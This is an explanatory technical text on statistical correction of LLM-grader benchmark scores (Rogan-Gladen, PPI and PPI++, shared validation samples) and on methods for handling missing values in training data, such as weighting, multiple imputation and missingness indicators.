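Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Let *n* be the number of test answers, *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of right and wrong answers in the validation sample, and *Se* and *Sp* the sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

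[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

For model A, with 1,000 test answers and 100 validation answers of each kind, this is

(0.000202 + 0.000441 + 0.000189) / 0.36 ≈ 0.0023.

The corrected score's standard error is the square root of its variance, 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. The raw score's standard error is 1.4 points, but this doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. Grading an unlimited number of test answers would reduce the corrected score's standard error only to 4.2 points, because the remaining error comes from the validation sample.

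Lee and colleagues checked such intervals in simulations with the same sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes. With a small adjustment for limited samples, their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the point where the grader's errors cancel. The formula assumes that the grader marked every test answer, so unanswered questions must be handled separately.

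### Dividing the human labels between right and wrong answers

If a model is usually right, the grader's sensitivity affects its score more than the specificity does, so more of the validation answers should be right ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the best ratio:

*m*₁ : *m*₀ = θ√(*Se*(1 − *Se*)) : (1 − θ)√(*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)).

For model A, the best division of 200 labels is 121 right answers and 79 wrong ones, which lowers the standard error only from 4.8 to 4.7 points. The division matters more for a model that is right 95% of the time, where 185 right answers and 15 wrong ones give a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 5.1 for an equal split.

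The ratio depends on quantities that testers do not know in advance. Lee and colleagues propose an approximate procedure:

1. Collect a pilot sample of, for example, ten right and ten wrong answers, and compare the grader's verdicts with people's.
2. Estimate the sensitivity and specificity, adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each count so that neither estimate is exactly 0 or 1.
3. Set *m*₀/*m*₁ to (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)].
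4. Collect the remaining labels in that ratio.

The approximation works best when sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. For model A it gives about 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, almost the same as the exact formula gives.

But nobody knows which answers are right until a person has marked them. Finding 100 wrong answers from model A would mean marking about 333 random answers, which would be enough to measure its accuracy directly with a standard error of 2.5 points. Looking for wrong answers among those the grader rejected is quicker, but it makes the specificity look too high unless the tester weights the results, as in the correction for partial verification bias. A simple random sample of 200 answers would contain about 140 right and 60 wrong, and the corrected score would again have a standard error of 4.8 points.

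### Prediction-powered inference

With a random sample of the tested model's own answers, a tester can correct the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It measures how much the grader overstates the score in the validation sample and subtracts that amount from the test score:

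PPI estimate = test pass rate − (validation pass rate − validation accuracy according to people).

Suppose people judge 140 of 200 validation answers correct (70%) and the grader passes 144 (72%). The grader overstates accuracy by 2 points, so subtracting 2 points corrects a test pass rate of 72% to 70%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the people's marks and adds a weighted adjustment from the grader:

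PPI++ estimate = validation accuracy according to people + λ × (test pass rate − validation pass rate).

If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the grader, and if λ is 1, it is the same as ordinary PPI. The software chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. For yes/no marks, with *m* validation answers, the best value is

λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × Cov(human mark, grader's mark) / Var(grader's mark),

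which is 0.52 for model A.

The table compares the methods on model A, whose true accuracy is 70%, using 200 human labels and 1,000 other test answers. The last column gives each method's average estimate if the validation answers come from a harder set, on which the model is right half the time, but the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Method | Standard error with a random validation sample | Estimate with the harder validation sample |
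|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points | 50% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.8 points | **70%** |
| PPI | 3.2 points | 62% |
| PPI++ | **2.7 points** | 56% |

Rogan-Gladen is the least precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and does not use the share of answers they marked right (140 of 200). For the same reason, it still works when the validation sample has a different share of right answers from the test set. Lee and colleagues simulated a true test accuracy of 50% with validation accuracies from 25% to 75%, and Rogan-Gladen was the only method they tested that stayed unbiased. PPI was among the methods that did not.

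Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large random samples unless the grader is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve for yes/no marks. In simulations, PPI++ confidence intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

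Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as human labels. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 35 to 44 for PPI. Those for Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. A standard calculation from the human votes alone gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points, narrower than any of these. The graders predicted people's votes poorly and seem to have added no precision.

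PPI++ is therefore the better default when people can mark a random sample of the tested model's answers. Rogan-Gladen is for validation samples whose share of right answers differs from the tested model's, such as an older labelled set, and it is safe only if the grader's error rates are the same for both sets of answers. They may differ, since wrong answers to harder questions may be more plausible and easier for the grader to accept by mistake.

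### When a grader saves human labels

In the example, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 290. Even with unlimited marks from the grader, they would be only as informative as 320. This limit is *m*/(1 − ρ²), where *m* is the number of human labels and ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's marks and people's, here 0.375. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a grader when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not using it when ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not correct scores when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

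The Rogan-Gladen correction needs an accurate grader to be more precise than having people mark the same number of random answers. Lee and colleagues found that if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even with unlimited grading. At 90%, the corrected score is more precise when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for greater precision, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

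Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. The Rogan-Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than direct marking in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, it needed fewer in none of them. The true number for MMLU-Pro is probably below six, because the calculation assumed the best division of labels and left out the work of finding enough wrong answers.

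A grader can have a high agreement rate and still be poor. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting the scores it gave would have taken four times as many human labels as having people mark the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that marked every answer as correct would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

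Without a grader, a tested model's stated confidence can still somewhat reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and labeled a random sample from each group, with larger groups contributing proportionally more answers. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The method works even if the model is overconfident, as long as its more confident answers are more often right. Labeling the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because few answers fell into the low-confidence groups.

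### Youden's J and the danger of reusing a validation sample

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is the same *J* that determines whether reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier moves towards right answers. It is called Youden's *J*, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 as a rating for diagnostic tests. If a grader's *J* is 0, no correction can recover the true accuracy from its marks.

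Using one validation sample for several models saves labels and appears to make comparisons more precise. When two models share the same sensitivity and specificity estimates, most of the error in those estimates cancels out:

θ_B − θ_A = (*p*_B − *p*_A) / *J*.

The 10-point gap between models A and B has a standard error of about 3.3 points if they share one validation sample and 6.8 points if each has its own sample of the same size. But sharing a sample assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 for model A but 0.8 for model B, perhaps because model B explains its answers in an unfamiliar style. Model B's pass rate then falls to 70%, and correcting it with model A's error rates gives 66.7%, which puts model B 3 points behind model A even though model B is better.

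Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four MMLU-Pro subjects. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the right option. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels, with a third of the questions for validation and the rest as the test. The estimated values of *J* were:

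| Subject | Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 | Mistral Large grading Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 4 grading Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 grading Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. On the validation questions, the grader, Mistral Large, marked about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong, but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. On the test questions, it marked 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers as correct and 82.6% of Qwen 2.5's, so Gemma 3 trailed by 12.7 points in the raw scores.

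The shared correction used error rates from Qwen 2.5's answers, as a developer might when testing a new model with labels from an old one. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen 2.5's *J* of 0.38 gives about −33 points. As long as *J* is positive, this correction can only widen the raw gap, not reverse it. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in biology, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
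|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Using separate samples removed the false certainty from Rogan-Gladen but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead. Because *J* is so low for Gemma 3, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the validation labels, so it probably overstated the lead because Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on the validation questions.

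Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model before sharing a sample, and not sharing if the values clearly differ, as they did in biology. In mathematics, the confidence intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 5.7 or 8.9 points, even though the models were almost tied. A small difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify sharing.

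Testers should also compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately across models, because different pairs can have the same *J*. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 for one model, and the reverse for another, *J* is 0.6 for both. If the second model is right 70% of the time, the grader passes 52% of its answers, and correcting that pass rate with the grader's error rates for the first model gives 37%.

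### When to prefer the raw score

A corrected score can be less accurate than the raw one when the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel. Model A's raw score is 2 points too high and has a standard error of 1.4 points, so its typical error is about 2.5 points. The Rogan-Gladen score has almost no bias, but its typical error is 4.8 points. But if model A's true accuracy were 30%, its raw score would be 48%, and the corrected score would be far more accurate despite a standard error of 6.1 points.

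Testers can estimate the raw score's bias only from the validation sample, which may be too small to show whether the bias is 2 points or 8. PPI++ largely avoids the choice. Its typical error for model A is 2.7 points, almost as low as the raw score's, and it does not depend on the errors cancelling out.

Raw scores are also enough for ranking models if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them and *J* is positive. The more accurate model then has the higher expected pass rate, and only the size of the gap needs correcting. Without evidence that the error rates are equal, the ranking may be wrong too. In law, Mistral Large, as the grader, passed 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers when only 33.4% were right. It overrated Qwen 2.5 by nearly as much, which is the only reason the raw gap between the two models was almost exactly right.

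A raw comparison can also mislead when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader with a slight bias towards one system makes a small false difference look certain.

Some validation samples cannot support a correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, the paper estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot recover defects from a flag rate of zero. In such cases, testers should estimate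 accuracy from a larger random sample of human labels and present the raw figure only as the grader's pass rate.

Sensitivity also has to be measured in the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* estimated that its grader caught about 20% of defect patterns, but the score counted individual conversation turns. A pattern may appear in many turns, so the corrected figures are only a rough guide.

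### When the human labels are wrong

Corrections based on human labels estimate the score that the labelers would have given. If model A gets 70% of answers right, but labelers mistakenly reject 5% of its right answers and pass 5% of its wrong ones, they mark 68% of its answers right. With a random validation sample, Rogan-Gladen and PPI both converge on that 68%. Errors in an answer key have the same effect when the key replaces human labels.

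If testers know how often people make mistakes, they can apply Rogan-Gladen again, this time to the people:

(0.68 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.70.

Experts can estimate those error rates by rechecking a random sample of the human labels, including both "right" and "wrong" marks. The final interval should also include the sampling error from this recheck. If there are only a few hundred labels, it is simpler for experts to correct them all.

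The second correction also needs a validation sample with the same share of right answers as the test. Human labelers put some wrong answers in the "right" group and some right answers in the "wrong" group, so the grader's apparent error rates depend on the share of answers that are truly right. If only half the validation answers were truly right, the two corrections together would give about 75% for model A. Rogan-Gladen protects against this kind of shift only when the labels are accurate.

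When no reference better than human grading exists, testers can report a range for the true accuracy. If the human graders' sensitivity and specificity are equal and between 90% and 100%, an estimate of 68% based on their grades corresponds to a true accuracy of 68% to 72.5%.

Mistakes that human labellers share with the grader are harder to detect, because they make the grader look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed labellers the grader's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

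On matters of judgement, what the corrected score measures depends on who supplies the human labels. The grader in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* agreed with a panel of experts but not with a panel of crowd workers. A score corrected with one panel's labels would not estimate the other panel's ratings, so testers need to decide whose judgement they want to measure before they collect labels.

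## Handling missing values in training data

Corrections for wrong labels and faulty graders start from a recorded value. Where a value is missing, there is nothing to correct, so a developer has to drop the record, estimate the value or use a model that accepts gaps. The choice depends on why the value is absent and what the data are for. A developer may want to predict new cases or to estimate a relationship, such as the effect of smoking on blood pressure, which statisticians call inference. A workable procedure has five steps:

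1. Find the codes and default values that hide missing entries.
2. Tabulate which values are missing together, and for whom.
3. Find out why each value is absent.
4. Choose a method that fits the reason and the purpose.
5. Test how much the results depend on the method's assumption.

### Finding hidden gaps

Many files code missing entries as a number such as −99 or 999, or as a default date such as 1 January 1900. A frequency table for each column usually reveals these codes, because one odd value appears far too often.

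Missing values are harder to find when they are recorded as plausible defaults. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe a US healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health figures showed that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or football stadium, without the provider being told. If the tested adults resembled the region's other adults, the records missed about half of the vaccinated people. The gap came to light only when the records were compared with the public health figures.

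Next, the developer should check which values are missing together. If height, weight and blood pressure are always missing in the same rows, one skipped appointment may explain all three. The developer should also compare the people who have a value with those without it. *Sensitivity analysis*, a tutorial based on a study of people aged 85 and over in the Dutch city of Leiden, does this for blood pressure. People without a reading died much sooner than people with one, so the readings are not missing completely at random (MCAR).

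### Asking why each value is absent

A blank entry can mean that a value exists but nobody recorded it, or that there is no value to record. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, give the example of a shop's product table with a column for battery life. A laptop's entry may be blank because someone forgot to fill it in, but a book's is blank because books have no battery, so imputing a value for the book would introduce an error.

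In Zhang and colleagues' notation, *c* = 1 if a value does not apply and *r* = 1 if the recording process lost it. The file contains a value only when both are 0. Otherwise it contains "NA", whichever the cause, so the two causes cannot be separated without further information or assumptions. Their method fills each gap many times with a generative model. If the guesses for a gap vary widely, the method tends to treat the value as one that does not apply. This could misclassify a real value that is hard to predict. Where a rule is available, such as "books have no battery", it is safer to apply the rule and store "does not apply" and "not recorded" as separate codes.

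The people who collected the data often know why values are missing, even when the file does not record the reason. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes how intensive care staff may skip an overnight blood sugar check on a patient who does not speak English, because it would mean waking the patient and finding an interpreter. In one US database, English-speaking patients had about 8% more blood sugar measurements than other patients.

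El Mir and colleagues argue that healthcare data are essentially never missing at random, and that imputation can hide the social causes of the gaps. This is a good reason to doubt that data are missing completely at random (MCAR). But data can be missing at random (MAR) in the technical sense even when the causes are social, as long as the dataset records those causes. For example, a developer who learned about the interpreter problem could add each patient's language to the dataset.

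### Why the file cannot show whether gaps are MAR or MNAR

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they have debts, and the 100 are alike in every other recorded respect. Thirty answer yes, 30 answer no and 40 leave the question blank. The table gives two explanations.

| | Gaps are MAR | People with debts avoid the question (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|
| People with debts among the 40 blanks | 20 | 36 |
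| Response rate of people with debts | 30/50 = 60% | 30/66 = 45% |
| Response rate of people without debts | 30/50 = 60% | 30/34 = 88% |
| True share with debts | 50% | 66% |
| Contents of the file | 30 yes, 30 no, 40 blank | 30 yes, 30 no, 40 blank |

Both explanations produce the same file, so no calculation on the file can distinguish them, but new information can help. Morvan, Agholme and colleagues (2026), in *bigMICE*, note that MAR becomes more plausible when researchers collect more variables and include them in the analysis. Researchers can also contact a random sample of the 40 people again, as survey researchers have done since the 1940s. If 18 of 20 turn out to have debts, the gaps are clearly not MAR.

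### Using complete cases only

Dropping every incomplete record is the most common approach in clinical prediction models, according to *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025). This can discard most of the data. If each of 20 features is missing independently in 5% of records, only 36% of records are complete.

The people whose records remain may also be unrepresentative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Keeping only patients with plenty of data therefore selects sicker ones.

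Analysing only the complete cases can still give the right answer when data are missing not at random (MNAR). *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert et al., 2026) points out that a regression slope stays unbiased if the relationship is linear and whether a value is missing depends only on the predictor. Suppose a researcher is studying how spending rises with income, and high earners hide their incomes. The average income of the remaining people is too low, but they lie around the same line, so the slope is right. Standard imputation could bias the slope, because it would fill in the hidden incomes as if they resembled the reported ones.

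### Weighting the complete cases

Inverse-probability weighting keeps only the complete records but counts each one in proportion to the number of people it represents. The idea comes from survey sampling, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952.

Suppose a dataset has 500 younger and 500 older people. Eighty percent of the younger people have complete records, and 20% of those with complete records have a certain disease. Only 40% of the older people have complete records, and 50% of these have the disease.

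1. Estimate each group's chance of a complete record: 0.8 and 0.4.
2. Give each complete record a weight of one divided by that chance: 1.25 and 2.5.
3. Compute the weighted share with the disease: (80 × 1.25 + 100 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 35%.

The unweighted share is 180/600, or 30%, which is too low because older people are underrepresented. With many variables, a regression model usually estimates the chances in step 1.

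The method needs the data to be MAR given the variables behind the weights. It also needs everyone to have some chance of a complete record, a condition called positivity. If no older person had a complete record, weighting could not represent older people. If only 2% did, each would count as 50 people, and a few unusual individuals could dominate the result. Weighting also ignores everything in the incomplete records.

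Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) recover some of that information in *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* by extending prediction-powered inference, the method that corrects a model grader's scores with a sample of human labels. For each pattern of missing values, they hide the same entries in complete records, fill them in with a machine-learning model, and use the known values to correct for the model's errors. They prove that in large samples, with the best tuning, the resulting estimates are at least as precise as those from weighting alone, however poor the model's predictions are. Their approach still depends on MAR and positivity.

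### Filling each gap once

Single imputation replaces each gap with one value. The simplest choice is the column's average, but it distorts relationships. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.50 and 40% of the values of one are MCAR. The correlation after imputation depends on how the developer fills the gaps:

| Value used to fill the gap | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| The column's average | 0.39 |
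| The value predicted from the other variable | 0.60 |
| The predicted value plus random variation | 0.50 |

Filling in missing values with averages weakens the correlation because the averages are unrelated to the other variable, while filling them in with predictions strengthens it because the predictions all lie exactly on a line. Adding random variation of the right size to the predictions restores the correlation, but the software still treats guesses as measurements, so its confidence intervals are too narrow. Averages make the intervals even narrower. In this example, the usual 95% interval around the column's mean would be only 60% as wide as it should be and would contain the true mean about 76% of the time.

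### Multiple imputation by chained equations

Donald Rubin developed multiple imputation to take account of this uncertainty. The analyst fills the gaps several times with different random draws, analyses each completed dataset separately and combines the results. A popular way to produce the draws is multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which van Buuren (2007), in *Multiple imputation of discrete and continuous data by fully conditional specification*, compared with the alternative of modelling all the variables jointly. Morvan and colleagues describe the algorithm:

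1. Fill every gap with a random draw from the recorded values in the same column.
2. Take the first incomplete column. Using the rows where it has a recorded value, fit a regression that predicts it from all the other columns.
3. Draw a plausible set of regression coefficients, since the fitted ones are themselves uncertain. Replace the column's gaps with random draws from the resulting predictions.
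4. Do the same for the next incomplete column, using the latest imputed values in the others.
5. Go through all the columns repeatedly until the imputed values show no further trend.
6. Run the whole procedure again from step 1 for each additional dataset.

Each column can have its own type of model, such as logistic regression for yes/no values. A common option for numbers is predictive mean matching, which finds people with similar predicted values and copies the recorded value of one of them. It cannot produce values such as a negative age or 2.4 children unless they are already in the data.

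A tutorial from the University of Zurich (2026) uses the free R package `mice`, in which `mice()` produces several datasets with the gaps filled, `with()` runs the analysis on each and `pool()` combines the results. Three to ten datasets are typical, though some analyses need more. For very large files, Morvan and colleagues wrote a version that moves data between memory and disk, so that an ordinary laptop can process millions of records.

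Rubin's rules combine the results from the completed datasets. Suppose *m* = 5 datasets give regression slopes of 0.50, 0.54, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.47, each with a standard error of 0.04.

- The combined estimate is the average, 0.50.
- The within-imputation variance *W* is the average squared standard error: 0.04² = 0.0016.
- The between-imputation variance *B* is the variance of the five estimates: (0² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.02² + 0.03²) / 4 = 0.00095.
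- The total variance is *T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B* = 0.0016 + 1.2 × 0.00095 = 0.00274.

The standard error is √0.00274, or about 0.052. About 42% of the total variance (0.00114 of 0.00274) comes from the missing values. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.61, whereas the first dataset alone would have given 0.42 to 0.58. The factor 1/*m* allows for the limited number of imputations. With a very large number of imputations and the same *B*, the standard error would fall only to 0.0505.

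Standard MICE assumes that data are MAR and that its regressions are correctly specified. If the effect of a drug differs between men and women but the imputation model leaves this out, the imputed values will make the difference look smaller. For inference, the imputation model must include the outcome, or the imputed values will be unrelated to it and weaken the relationship under study. The separate regressions also may not fit together into any single joint distribution, which is a theoretical weakness of the method.

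### Shifting the imputed values

Delta adjustment tests how much a conclusion depends on the MAR assumption. The analyst imputes the missing values as if they were MAR, adds a fixed amount δ to each imputed value, and repeats the analysis with larger values of δ until the conclusion changes.

Suppose a hospital compares recovery scores out of 100 under two treatments. The average is 70 for treatment A, with 30% of scores missing, and 65 for treatment B, with 10% missing. If MAR imputation gives about the same averages for the missing patients, treatment A leads by 5 points. After the shift, the lead is

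(70 + 0.3δ) − (65 + 0.1δ) = 5 + 0.2δ.

If the standard error stays near 1.5, the lead stops being statistically significant at a δ of about −10 and disappears at −25. The analyst can then ask clinicians whether patients without a score might have done 10 points worse than similar patients with one. If only treatment A has side effects that make patients drop out, the analyst might apply the shift only to treatment A, and the lead would disappear at about −17.

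*Sensitivity analysis* applies delta adjustment to the Leiden blood pressure data. A developer can run the same test by training a model on several versions of a training set, each with the imputed values shifted by a different amount, and comparing the models' decisions on the same cases. If the decisions barely change, it matters little whether the values are missing at random (MAR).

### When prediction is the goal

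Multiple imputation is designed to give unbiased estimates and intervals of the right width, whereas a predictive model needs to give accurate outputs for new cases, which will also have missing values. The imputation method used in training must therefore work on one new patient at a time, when a doctor needs a prediction and the outcome is still unknown. This rules out imputation models that include the outcome, as inference requires.

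Digitale and colleagues compared methods for handling missing values on records of 886 patients and 1,220 periods on a ventilator in a children's intensive care unit. They filled the original gaps (18.2% of values) to create a complete dataset. They then removed values in different amounts and by different mechanisms, producing 300 incomplete datasets for each of two outcomes. The models predicted whether a child could safely come off the ventilator and what the child's blood pressure would be four hours later.

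Carrying each patient's last recorded value forward generally gave better predictions than the other imputation methods, including multiple imputation. The average improvement was only 1.28%, but the method takes very little computation. Models that accept missing values directly also performed reasonably well. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing.

The result probably depends on frequent measurements, since a reading from four hours ago is a good guide to the present but one from four years ago may not be. The design may also have favoured carrying values forward, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps with straight lines between neighbouring readings, which makes a patient's values look steadier than they are.

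### When a gap is itself informative

Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing result can be a sign that the patient is healthier. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For many common tests, the timing of the order predicted death within three years better than the result did.

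A developer can mark missing values with a missingness indicator, a column that is 1 where a value is missing and 0 elsewhere, and fill each gap with a constant such as zero or the average. When a study is estimating effects, indicators can bias the results even if the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). For example, a study cannot fully adjust for smoking in patients whose smoking status is missing, so its estimate of another variable's effect may include part of the effect of smoking.

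Indicators work for prediction as long as people keep recording data in the same way. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable risk factor and one that nobody measures. Doctors skipped the measurement for about half the patients, mostly those at low risk. Groenwold trained models on these data and applied them to 20,000 new patients under four recording habits. The table gives the c-statistic, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5.

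| Measurements among the new patients | Model with an indicator | Model with imputation by chained equations |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | **0.699** | 0.622 |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | **0.663** |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 | Not possible |

When doctors' measuring habits stayed the same, the indicator model beat even a model trained and tested on complete measurements (0.663), because a doctor's decision not to measure also reflected the hidden risk factor. When a random half of patients had no measurement, the model still assigned those patients a low risk, and its predictions were little better than guesses. When everyone had a measurement, it ranked patients as well as the complete-data model but overestimated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average, because having a measurement was associated with higher risk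 in the training data.

The imputation model's score of 0.663 for a random half is probably too high, because Groenwold used the outcome to impute values for the new patients as well, and a doctor would not yet know the outcome. The simulation is therefore better evidence that indicators can fail than that imputation would solve the problem.

The model can itself change doctors' testing habits. If doctors learn that ordering a cholesterol test raises a patient's predicted risk, they may order it for different patients. Groenwold expects this to be less likely when software calculates the risk in the background than when doctors fill in a score chart. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* raises another concern, that a model's prediction may only reflect a suspicion the doctor already had. For example, a sepsis warning is of little use to a doctor if it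 is based on that doctor's own order for a specialised sepsis test.

One solution is to choose a method for each variable based on how it will be recorded when the model is in use. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* treats a missing entry for a condition such as diabetes as meaning that the patient does not have it. It specifies missingness indicators for tests that doctors will still order selectively once the model is in use, and imputation by chained equations for variables that should be complete by then.

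### When recording habits change without a marker

Zhou and colleagues call a change in the pattern of gaps "missingness shift". They prove that a model with markers for missing values can remain correct after the change if the gaps are MCAR or depend only on variables that are always recorded. Without markers, the best model changes, and the old one can do worse than predicting the average for everyone.

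Their vaccination example shows why. Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated, and the risk of severe illness is 2% for vaccinated patients and 10% for the rest. The hospital's records identify a random half of the vaccinated patients. The 60% of patients with no vaccination on file are then a mixture of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and their average risk is

(0.40 × 2% + 0.20 × 10%) / 0.60 ≈ 4.7%.

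If the hospital adds a vaccination question to its intake form and everyone answers, "no vaccination on file" will mean that the patient is unvaccinated. The true risk for this group will then be 10%, but the old model will still predict 4.7%.

The hospital could have avoided this by asking a random half of patients and marking the others "not asked". A model would have learned a risk of 2% for "yes", 10% for "no" and 3.6% for "not asked", and all three would remain correct.

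Zhou and colleagues also show how to repair a model when no marker exists, without using new outcomes or the true vaccination rate. The share of patients with a vaccination on file has risen from 40% to 80%. If the patients have not changed and the omissions were random, the newly identified patients must have the same 2% risk as those identified before. The overall risk is still 3.6%, so the remaining 20% of patients must have a risk of (3.6% − 0.8 × 2%) / 0.2 = 10%. The calculation is invalid if vaccination itself has become more common.

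*MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) describes a way to prepare a model for unforeseeable changes in the pattern of missing values. The method hides extra values at random during training and trains the model to give the same prediction with and without them. In the paper's tests on standard tabular datasets, it outperformed existing methods under a range of shifts. Random hiding prepares a model for having fewer values, but it may not help when values go missing for a new reason, so it is still worth tracking the share of missing values in each column after release and investigating any sudden change.

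### Language models as imputers

A language model can use general knowledge to fill in missing survey answers. For example, it can predict a 70-year-old Texan churchgoer's views on gun control. Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether such predictions support valid inference. They took 140 opinion questions from 14 US surveys, drew 500 respondents for each and removed half of the answers. They then filled the gaps, estimated the relationship between each opinion and political ideology, and checked whether the 95% confidence interval contained the value from the full pool of respondents.

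The table shows how often it did. A zero-shot model saw only the respondent's characteristics, while the others also saw 100 similar respondents' answers.

| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, zero-shot | 64% | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen3-30B, 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Chained equations with predictive mean matching | **96%** | **95%** | 88% |
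| Incomplete records dropped | **96%** | 91% | **89%** |

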